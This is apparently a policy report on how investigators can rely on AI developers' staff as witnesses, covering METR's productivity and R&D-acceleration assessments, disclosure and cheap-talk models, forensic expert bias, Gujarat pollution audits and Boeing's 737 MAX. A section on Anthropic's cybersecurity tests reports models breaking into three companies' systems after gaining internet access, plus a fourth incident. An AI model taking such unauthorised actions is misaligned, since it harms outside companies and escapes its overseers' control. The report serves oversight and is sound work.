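These checks can catch careless answers, but people can also be consistently wrong, and the programmers in the 2025 trial might well have passed the checks. Survey respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the people and tasks were different and value differs from speed. But the survey cannot show whether respondents remembered correctly.

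METR therefore looked more closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had public results that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their descriptions did not match what it thought AI agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, although METR suspected the gain was in quantity or speed. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

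METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thought this was most likely because they knew about the 2025 trial and had lowered their estimates to be more realistic, but it accepted that they might have overcorrected. The sample was also unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while the response rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts.

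For developers that want to track how much AI is speeding up their research, METR recommended asking managers or productivity researchers about value. These people can compare many employees, whereas an engineer mainly knows one person's work.

### A twelvefold gain and a doubling

Anthropic later gave METR enough internal data to compare what staff believed with how fast the company's models were improving. METR worked there from August to October 2026 and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of its findings.

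Employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure staff had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them.

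The test results showed a smaller change. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on this index as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

It would be a mistake to conclude that the staff had exaggerated sixfold, because the two figures measure different things.

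| | Staff estimate | Benchmark estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A person's output in their own job | How fast the scores of Anthropic's models rise |
| Compared with | The same job without AI | The rate before October 2025, when staff already used some AI |
| Whom or what it covers | Users of the best internal model | Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones |
| Result | About 12 times | 1.9 times |

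A company can also contain many very productive people and still progress much more slowly than they do, because some work does not get faster. An engineer may write code in a twelfth of the time and then wait just as long as before for a training run to finish. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a 12-fold gain applied to 55% of the work, total speed would rise by a factor of 1/(0.45 + 0.55/12), or about 2. The 55% is illustrative, since METR did not publish any such share. A threefold gain on 75% of the work would also double total speed, so the doubling is compatible with the staff's estimate but equally compatible with a much smaller gain.

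Specialists disagree about how individual gains translate into overall progress. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI would have to help its staff about ten times as much as it then did to double the pace of progress, which would mean a gain of roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold gain would be enough, if that meant staff did the same work five times as fast. An official who heard "12 times" from an engineer could draw very different conclusions depending on which estimate was right.

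### Disagreement among the best-informed people

The benchmark figure also depends on the method of analysis and the models included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models might be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

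METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They were less sure about messier work that is hard to grade. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The only other cause they were confident in ruling out was faster growth in the computing power used for training.

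Better access to insiders did not remove the uncertainty about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that the two employees it worked with most closely were probably the best-informed people at Anthropic on this subject. Both spent a lot of time collecting and discussing data. Yet researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to fit the evidence together, and as METR received more detail, it changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work.

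Some well-informed outsiders were also wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. Anthropic's staff may have overestimated their own gains, but they seem to have been right that AI was making a large difference.

Readers cannot take the comparison much further. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative and refused a few requests for data. Anthropic said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster, a reasonable concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. But outsiders cannot see which evidence divided METR's team, or check whether they would have reached the same conclusion. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely too much on its judgement.

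METR could also compare the public and private versions of a statement Anthropic made in August. Publicly, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

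The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was. Scripps News quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

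### The test sessions Anthropic missed

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions of its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. In July 2026 it announced that its models had broken into the systems of three companies. A mistake in the set-up had given the models access to the open internet.

In August, Anthropic discovered that the review had missed a set of sessions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that these sessions led the company to a fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September and engaged METR to investigate all the incidents.

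The figure 141,006 is only the number of sessions Anthropic reviewed, though such an exact count makes the search sound complete. The company may have read them all correctly. Its error was in the list of sessions to review, so reading those sessions more carefully would not have revealed it.

The missed sessions may also have been unusual. Three incidents in 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000. If each incident occupied one session and the missed sessions were like the rest, 1,000 of them would have had only about a 2% chance of containing another incident. There may have been many more than 1,000, or Anthropic may have been unlucky. But searches often miss records because those records are different, for example because a team stored them in another system or ran the test in an unusual way. An investigator should ask a developer how it compiled its list of sessions, and check the list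 against an independent record such as bills for computing time.

### Which statements have held up

The table combines these cases with those from OpenAI that METR and others could check.

| Kind of statement | What happened when somebody checked |
|---|---|
| Facts that staff could look up | OpenAI's exact times for 20 agent actions agreed with METR's estimates to within a few minutes; Anthropic miscounted one blank survey answer |
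| Estimates of how much AI helped | The programmers in the 2025 trial were wrong about the direction; two very large claims in METR's survey appeared overstated; Anthropic's 12-fold figure remains untested |
| Explanations of causes | OpenAI's explanation of its low ARC-AGI-3 score held up when it changed the settings; its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery remains a hypothesis |
| Claims that a search had found everything | Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident |

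Staff were most accurate when they could consult a record, though they can still make mistakes in summarising it, as the miscounted survey answer shows. Outsiders make such mistakes too, as METR did when it misread an agent's name at OpenAI. These errors are usually easy to correct once both sides can see the original.

Estimates were the least accurate, especially when people had to imagine how their work would have gone without AI. An investigator can still treat them as a reason to look for measurements, but should not use a figure such as "12 times" in a risk forecast.

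Outsiders can trust a causal explanation more if someone can test it with an experiment. This was far easier for the ARC-AGI-3 score than for GPT-4o's flattery.

Only one case in the table tests a claim of completeness. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack also left out most of the relevant activity, but OpenAI had not presented it as complete. Anthropic later made another claim of completeness in its assurance to the Australian parliament about government systems, and no outsider has published a check of it.

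There are fewer than ten cases here, and only the 2025 trial compared people's beliefs with a controlled measurement of the same thing. No regulator, court or legislature carried out any of the checks. The cases also do not show how often insiders are wrong, because outsiders tend to check claims they already doubt, and companies do not announce every mistake they find. To calculate an error rate, an investigator would have to record insiders' claims before anyone knows whether they are true and then test them, as METR did with its 16 programmers.

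## How an interest in the outcome distorts testimony

The 16 programmers who misjudged how much AI helped them had no obvious reason to mislead METR, but staff at an AI developer often have a reason to prefer one answer, because it may affect whether the regulator delays a product or fines the company. This interest can distort their testimony even if nobody lies. A witness may leave out an awkward fact, speak vaguely, or choose the more favorable of two plausible interpretations of a test result.

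Economists have built mathematical models of this problem since the early 1980s, and several research teams have measured it in experiments. None of the work described here was about AI developers, so applying it to their staff takes some judgement.

### What insiders stand to gain or lose

| Interest | Example | Where it probably pulls the account |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | An engineer's manager will read the record of her interview | Towards the employer's position |
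| Shares | A researcher holds shares that he cannot yet sell | Towards whatever supports the company's value |
| Loyalty | A tester would have to criticise a friend who approved the release | Towards colleagues |
| Legal exposure | A manager signed the attestation that the investigator is checking | Towards saying little, or blaming somebody else |
| Future employment | A contractor hopes for a permanent job in the industry | Towards developers in general |
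| Grievance | The company dismissed the witness or ignored her warnings | Against the developer |
| Rival employment | A former employee now works for a competitor | Against this developer, though perhaps not against the industry |
| Public causes | An employee campaigns for a pause in AI development | Towards a higher estimate of risk |

These interests can be large. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if an investigation reduced the company's value by a tenth. She would still have this interest after leaving the company if she kept her shares.

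The same interest can lead a witness to exaggerate on one question and understate on another. A developer may want investors to hear that its models speed up research enormously and regulators to hear that the effect is modest. Anthropic staff told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR judged that the company's public report understated the acceleration. An investigator therefore has to ask, for each question, which answer would benefit the witness.

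A person with an interest in the outcome can still tell the truth. An employee, for example, may have a grievance because managers ignored a real problem she reported. Investigators have interests too, and METR acknowledged that its wish to stay on good terms with developers had affected some of its judgement calls.

### Statements that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when an informed person advises a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. The adviser can say anything without penalty and the decision-maker cannot check it, which economists call cheap talk. A company witness's opinion that a model is "low risk" comes close to cheap talk if the investigator has no records and cannot prove the witness insincere.

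Suppose the risk from a model is a number r between 0 and 1, and that the regulator initially considers every value equally likely. The insider knows r. The regulator chooses a response y, where 0 means doing nothing and 1 means a ban, and wants y to match the risk. The insider wants a response that is lower by an amount b. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones, so their losses are

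regulator's loss = (y − r)²

insider's loss = (y − (r − b))²

With b = 0.05, the disagreement is small. If the risk is 0.6, the regulator wants a response of 0.6 and the insider wants 0.55. If the regulator believed every number it heard, the insider would report 0.55. A regulator who knew this would add 0.05 to every report, so the insider would report 0.5. The regulator would then have to add more, and exact numbers would soon become useless.

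Vague statements can still be credible, because an insider who wanted to understate the risk would have to report a whole category lower, and the regulator's response might then be too low even for the insider. Sobel and Crawford proved that the insider reports only which of several ranges contains the risk when the two sides are in equilibrium. This means that neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If all values of the risk are equally likely, the regulator responds with the midpoint of the reported range.

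The boundaries follow from one condition. Suppose two neighbouring ranges run from L to M and from M to U. An insider who finds that the risk is exactly M must be indifferent between naming the lower range and naming the upper one. The insider's preferred response, M − b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

M − b = ½ × [(L + M)/2 + (M + U)/2]

Rearranging this gives

U − M = (M − L) − 4b

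Each range is therefore narrower than the one below it by 4b. If N ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1, the lowest has a width of 1/N + 2b(N − 1) and the highest has a width of 1/N − 2b(N − 1). The highest range must have some width, which requires

2bN(N − 1) < 1

At b = 0.05, N(N − 1) must be less than 10. Three ranges satisfy this (3 × 2 = 6), but four do not (4 × 3 = 12). The insider can therefore send at most three different messages.

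| What the insider says | Risk it covers | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Low risk" | 0 to 0.533 | 0.267 |
| "Moderate risk" | 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.7 |
| "High risk" | 0.867 to 1 | 0.933 |

At the first boundary, the insider wants a response of 0.483, which is equally far from 0.267 and 0.7. "Low risk" is the least informative message because it covers more than half the scale, while "high risk" covers less than a seventh. An investigator can apply the same reasoning to real witnesses. An engineer who volunteers that a safeguard failed has said something fairly definite, but a colleague who calls the safeguard adequate has left a wide range of possibilities open.

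The vagueness harms both sides, and both would be better off if the insider could prove the exact risk. The regulator's typical error (the root mean square) is 0.289 if it hears nothing and 0.126 with three messages, but it would be zero if the insider could commit to telling the truth. The insider does not get a lower response on average, because the regulator knows about the bias and corrects for it.

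At b = 0.25, even two ranges are impossible, because 2 × 0.25 × 2 × 1 equals 1 and the condition requires a value below 1. The regulator then learns nothing from the insider and treats every model as having a risk of 0.5. An insider can agree with the regulator that riskier models need a stronger response and still be unable to say anything useful.

The result changes when the regulator has only two options. In his Stanford University course notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, Smith shows that a biased adviser can shift a decision between limited options. Suppose the regulator must either approve a model or block it, and wants to block it if the expected risk is above 0.5. An insider with b = 0.25 prefers a block only if the risk is above 0.75. The average risk is 0.375 when this insider recommends approval and 0.875 when the insider recommends a block, so the regulator should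 follow either recommendation. It then blocks a quarter of models instead of the half it would block with full information, and models with risks between 0.5 and 0.75 reach the public.

Smith also covers an adviser who wants the same thing whatever the facts are. An employee who wants approval at any level of risk, perhaps because she plans to sell shares next month, will always recommend approval, so the regulator learns nothing about the risk from her recommendation.

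Real testimony differs from the model mainly in that the regulator rarely knows how biased a witness is, and false statements often carry a penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses cases between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and hard evidence. In these cases, people can lie but are penalised for it, as with sworn testimony to the US Federal Trade Commission. An opinion about risk is closer to cheap talk even under oath, because a prosecutor would have to prove that the witness did not hold it.

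### Evidence that somebody can check

A developer can also hand over a test report with its logs, which an investigator can verify. In models that build on *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an interested party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The result is almost the opposite of that in cheap-talk models.

Suppose every developer holds one test result that measures its model's safety from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with all values equally likely. The regulator knows that the results exist, and each developer wants to look as safe as possible. At first, only developers with results above 0.9 publish them. The average among the silent developers is then 0.45, so a developer with a result of 0.8 would look safer if it published. Every developer above 0.45 now publishes, which lowers the average among the silent to 0.225. Those above 0.225 then publish too, and this continues until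 only the worst possible result could remain hidden. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains this "unravelling" with students who decide whether to reveal their grades.

A regulator can get all the evidence without a subpoena by assuming the worst about anything the company leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) identified three requirements for this: the regulator must reason strategically, know which variables matter, and understand what the interested party wants. A regulator that meets these requirements may not need to hear from an opponent of the company.

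OpenAI chose to report results for only 30 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench. An official who has seen only OpenAI's chart may not realise that anything is missing, while one who knows the full list can ask for the other 45 and be suspicious if OpenAI refuses. The regulator may not be legally able to punish a company because of that suspicion, but can use it to decide what to demand next.

OpenAI could also reply that it never ran the other 45 competitions. If the regulator can't rule that out, it can no longer assume the worst.

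### When the evidence may not exist

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers stay silent about information that would not help competitors. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information and cannot prove that he has none. Managers with bad news can then stay silent, because outsiders can't tell them apart from managers with no news.

Suppose a developer holds a test result with probability q. It publishes good results and withholds those below some threshold T. When the regulator hears nothing, its best estimate of the model's safety is

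[(1 − q) × ½ + qT × T/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

The first part of the top line covers developers with no result, whose models have an average safety of ½. The second covers developers hiding a result below T, whose models average T/2. The bottom line is the share of developers that are silent. A developer whose result is exactly T must be indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so T equals the whole expression. Multiplying out gives

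qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0

and the solution between 0 and 1 is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that a developer holds a result (q) | Results it withholds | Share of developers that are silent | Share of the silent that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.414 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | Below 0.240 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | Below 0.091 | 10% | 90% |

When half the developers have no result, most of the silent ones have nothing to hide, so the regulator cannot reasonably treat them all as dangerous, which benefits those that are. When 90% of developers have a result (q = 0.9), most of the silent ones are hiding theirs, but the regulator still cannot tell which ones.

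A duty to keep records works mainly by raising q, the probability that a developer has a result to disclose. Increasing q from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the withheld share of results from 41% to 24%. The last few percentage points still matter, because even if only one developer in 100 lacks a result, the others can withhold the worst 9%. Small gaps in a record-keeping rule, such as an exemption that outsiders cannot verify or a short retention period, therefore let many developers with poor results claim to have none. A log of deletions would help, because a company could then prove that a file had expired before anybody asked for it.

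Requiring developers only to keep their test results could backfire, because a developer can decide not to run a test that it expects its AI model to fail. It would then truthfully have nothing to disclose. Dye's 1985 model doesn't cover this choice, since it treats the probability that a firm has information as fixed. To prevent this, a regulator would have to require developers to run specific tests and keep the results, and would need enough technical knowledge to choose the tests.

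Companies may also ignore a legal duty to disclose. Dye (2013) assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of complying with one, including their chance of being caught and the damages they would then pay. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A developer that put its chance of being caught at one in ten would weigh an expected fine of at most 0.3% of turnover against the cost of, say, delaying its next model by three months.

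Disclosure can also hurt a developer, for example if a test report reveals training methods that a competitor could copy. Smith's notes cover this case too. If publishing causes a developer a loss c, measured on the same scale as safety, the disclosure threshold T solves T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. With a loss of 0.1, developers withhold every result below 0.2, even when the regulator knows that all the results exist. A regulator can reduce this loss by accepting the report in confidence. The public then learns less, but the developer has one less good reason to withhold it.

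### Whether a second informant helps

An investigator who distrusts one insider will naturally look for another. Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001) analyses a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn and cannot check what they say. Consulting both is always better than consulting one if they want to push the decision in opposite directions, but never better if they want to push it in the same direction. Even when the experts are opposed, a single round of statements still does not reveal everything, but a longer debate in which they can answer each other may.

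An employee who wants a weak regulatory response may understate a risk. A colleague who wants the same response has no reason to object, but a critic who wants a stronger one does. If the employee expects the critic to correct the statement, they have less to gain from understating the risk.

The nine researchers whom METR interviewed about the Hugging Face attack all worked for OpenAI. In Krishna and Morgan's model, which assumes that every expert knows everything relevant, nine witnesses with the same bias would be no better than one. In practice, interviewing several employees can produce more facts, because each may know about a different part of the event. But it protects much less against bias on questions where they all share the company's interest, such as whether the company could have stopped the attack sooner.

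Suitable opponents are harder to find in practice than in the model. A competitor's engineer may want the regulator to restrict this developer, but has never seen the developer's logs and may also want weak rules across the industry. A former employee may have left before the disputed tests. Even a critic who knows the facts cannot rebut a statement made in a private hearing, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from responding to other statements.

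The model also assumes that both experts want a stronger response when the risk is higher. If an executive wants approval and a campaigner wants a ban whatever the risk, the regulator learns nothing about the AI system from either recommendation. Documents are more useful in this case because each side has a reason to find the ones the other left out.

The investigator's own knowledge also matters. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties generally does not bring out the truth if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, although it can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An official who hears two engineers disagree about whether a harness was too weak needs a way to test the claim, for example by running the model with both versions of the harness.

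### Experts who knew which side had hired them

In these models, people distort their accounts deliberately, but an interest in the outcome may also change what they honestly believe. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real court cases cannot show whether working for one side changed an expert's opinion, because lawyers choose experts whom they expect to agree with them.

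In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues report paying 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders. They led some to believe, falsely, that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. Popular Science's *Researchers Expose Troubling Bias In Forensic Psychology* (2013), which counts 99 experts, reports that they all received the same four case files. The files came from real cases, but the assessments did not affect those cases.

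The experts scored each offender with two standard instruments. On the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, an assessor rates traits such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The Static-99R estimates the risk of another sexual offence, mostly from facts such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did in each of the three main cases. When the researchers compared every possible pairing of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in almost a third of the pairs.

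The experts had no job, shares or colleagues to protect. They had only a fee and a belief about who was paying it. Company staff have much stronger ties, so it would be surprising if they were immune to the same effect. But we can't use the three-point difference to estimate the error in an AI evaluation. Forensic experts also work in a system that expects two opposing sides, whereas many AI researchers would regard themselves as scientists who report what they find. Some joined a developer because they were worried about AI risk. Nobody has published a similar experiment on AI researchers.

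Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* points out that the effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which leaves less room for personal judgement than the PCL-R. This difference is probably the most useful finding for investigators. Asking an engineer whether an agent "meant to deceive" its operators resembles a PCL-R rating, while asking how many of 385 transcripts a monitoring program flagged is closer to a Static-99R item. An investigator can ask for the count first, then have a sample of the transcripts judged by someone who does not know which company made the model.

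### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with high pollution potential must have a private auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement. The experiment covered 473 factories, about half of them randomly assigned to the new arrangement.

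| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | From the factory, about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average | From a central fund, about 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Checks | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

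Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to factories under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for suspended particles, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The usual fee was too low to cover proper sampling, so some auditors probably invented their readings.

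Across all the pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this share by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from recruiting more honest people. Factories also responded to the more accurate audits by polluting less, especially the factories that had polluted most.

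The new system did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range. The experiment also can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories received them all together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, they say, a factory could have bribed its auditor, and if factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have kept bringing an auditor more work.

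The closest parallel in AI is an outside assessor that the developer chooses and need not invite back. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry, which removes part of the problem, but it still needed OpenAI's permission for access. A government could assign assessors to developers and pay the assessors from a common fund. Independence rules for regulator-appointed experts serve a similar purpose.

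The experiment applies less directly to employees, because a regulator cannot assign engineers to developers at random or take over their salaries. It could still copy the unannounced checks by giving each evaluation that a developer reports an independent 20% chance of being repeated. If the developer had falsified ten results, the regulator would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of repeating at least one of those evaluations.

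Repeating an AI evaluation is harder than taking a second air sample. The colleges in Gujarat used the same standard method as the auditors and measured the same pollutants at the same places. To repeat an AI evaluation, a regulator would need the same version of the model, the same harness and the same settings, and might have to ask the developer's staff how to use them. The regulator would also have to act on what it found. Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment, so the factories had reason to take accurate readings seriously.

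### Making witnesses declare their interests

Asking witnesses to declare their interests is easier than changing who pays them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found that virtually all policies meant to limit harm from conflicts of interest include disclosure. Disclosure seems sensible because people who know an adviser is biased can discount the advice.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which one participant guessed the value of a jar of coins with advice from another who had a better view of it. The guesser earned more for an accurate answer (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, 2021), while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the guess was high. The researchers compared advisers whose conflict they disclosed with advisers whose conflict they kept hidden.

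People generally did not discount the biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated more after giving a warning, both because they felt freer to do so and because they wanted to offset the discount they expected. An adviser who thinks a jar contains $15 and expects the other person to subtract $3 might say $20, and the other person's guess of $17 would still be too high.

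Later studies offer weaker evidence that disclosure harms the person receiving the advice. The same team published *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in 2011, and Sunita Sah published a direct replication in 2019. Sah reported that both studies found little or no evidence that disclosure made the guesses higher or less accurate. Disclosure may therefore do less harm than the 2005 experiment suggested, but these results give no reason to expect that it protects people.

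Studies of doctors also give mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for several kinds of drug. But after a federal law required disclosure of drug companies' payments, the average payment barely changed, and companies paid larger amounts to fewer doctors.

The coin experiment applies only partly to AI developers. Its participants were guessing about a jar of coins, with no professional reputation or legal duty at stake, whereas a company witness who exaggerates may face questions from specialists and a penalty for lying. Disclosure also adds little when the interest is obvious, as at the Australian hearing, where everyone knew that Jason Kwon worked for OpenAI. It would be more informative from a former employee who still holds shares, or from an academic whose laboratory depends on a developer for free computing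 time.

Even a perfect declaration of interests would not solve the problem that Sobel and Crawford described. In their model, the regulator knows the exact size of the insider's bias, but at b = 0.05 it still learns only whether the risk is low, moderate or high. An investigator gains more from using a declaration to decide which statements need supporting documents than from guessing how much to subtract for bias.

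## What aviation shows about relying on company experts

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks manufacturers' engineers to explain their records and also lets some of them approve parts of an aircraft on the government's behalf, while the manufacturer still pays their salaries. This arrangement failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, also needs manufacturers' engineers but limits them to helping establish the facts.

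### How Boeing's staff helped certify the 737 MAX

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft, the FAA has to certify that the design meets its safety rules. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. The Boeing employees who do this work for the FAA are called authorized representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and 42 FAA staff oversaw their work, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*.

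The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If the sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

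The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee had about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen interviews and information from whistleblowers. Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which Republican members called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the findings rest on Boeing's own emails, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the redesign of MCAS.

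| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned at the time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" might mean more certification work and pilot training | The description, but apparently not the reason for it |
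| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | Flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and training officials did not |
| Hours later | Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign |
| June 2016 | An authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation | Nothing from the representative |
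| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | Nothing until after the Lion Air crash |

The ten-second result mattered because FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) explains that Boeing used the four-second assumption to give MCAS a less critical safety rating and so avoid more complex assessments. But Boeing had recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorized representatives knew about it, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

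Boeing said it had not been required to share those documents, and the committee accepted that some of the representatives' omissions did not break any rules. A regulator could therefore have received every document the law required and still have misunderstood MCAS. AI evaluations carry the same risk, because a developer can hand over the results of every test on an agreed list without mentioning an alarming result from another test.

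Pilots who moved from the previous 737 to the MAX did not learn that MCAS existed. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally agreed that they needed no simulator training, and estimated that the computer-based course would take about two hours. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

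The authorized representatives were under pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee did not show that pressure caused each omission in the table, and some engineers may have sincerely thought the problem was minor. After the June 2016 test flight, one engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he did not think so.

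Even Boeing's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, did not know some essential facts about MCAS. He told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he was unaware that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on his engineers' advice. If the FAA had asked him whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, he might have given a wrong answer in good faith.

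### The FAA's own failures

Boeing and the FAA both contributed to the confusion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the stronger version of MCAS, but their colleagues in certification and training did not. A company witness could therefore have told one FAA office the truth and still left another uninformed.

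In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The audit also found that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). Because Boeing presented MCAS as a minor addition, FAA engineers had little reason to examine it closely.

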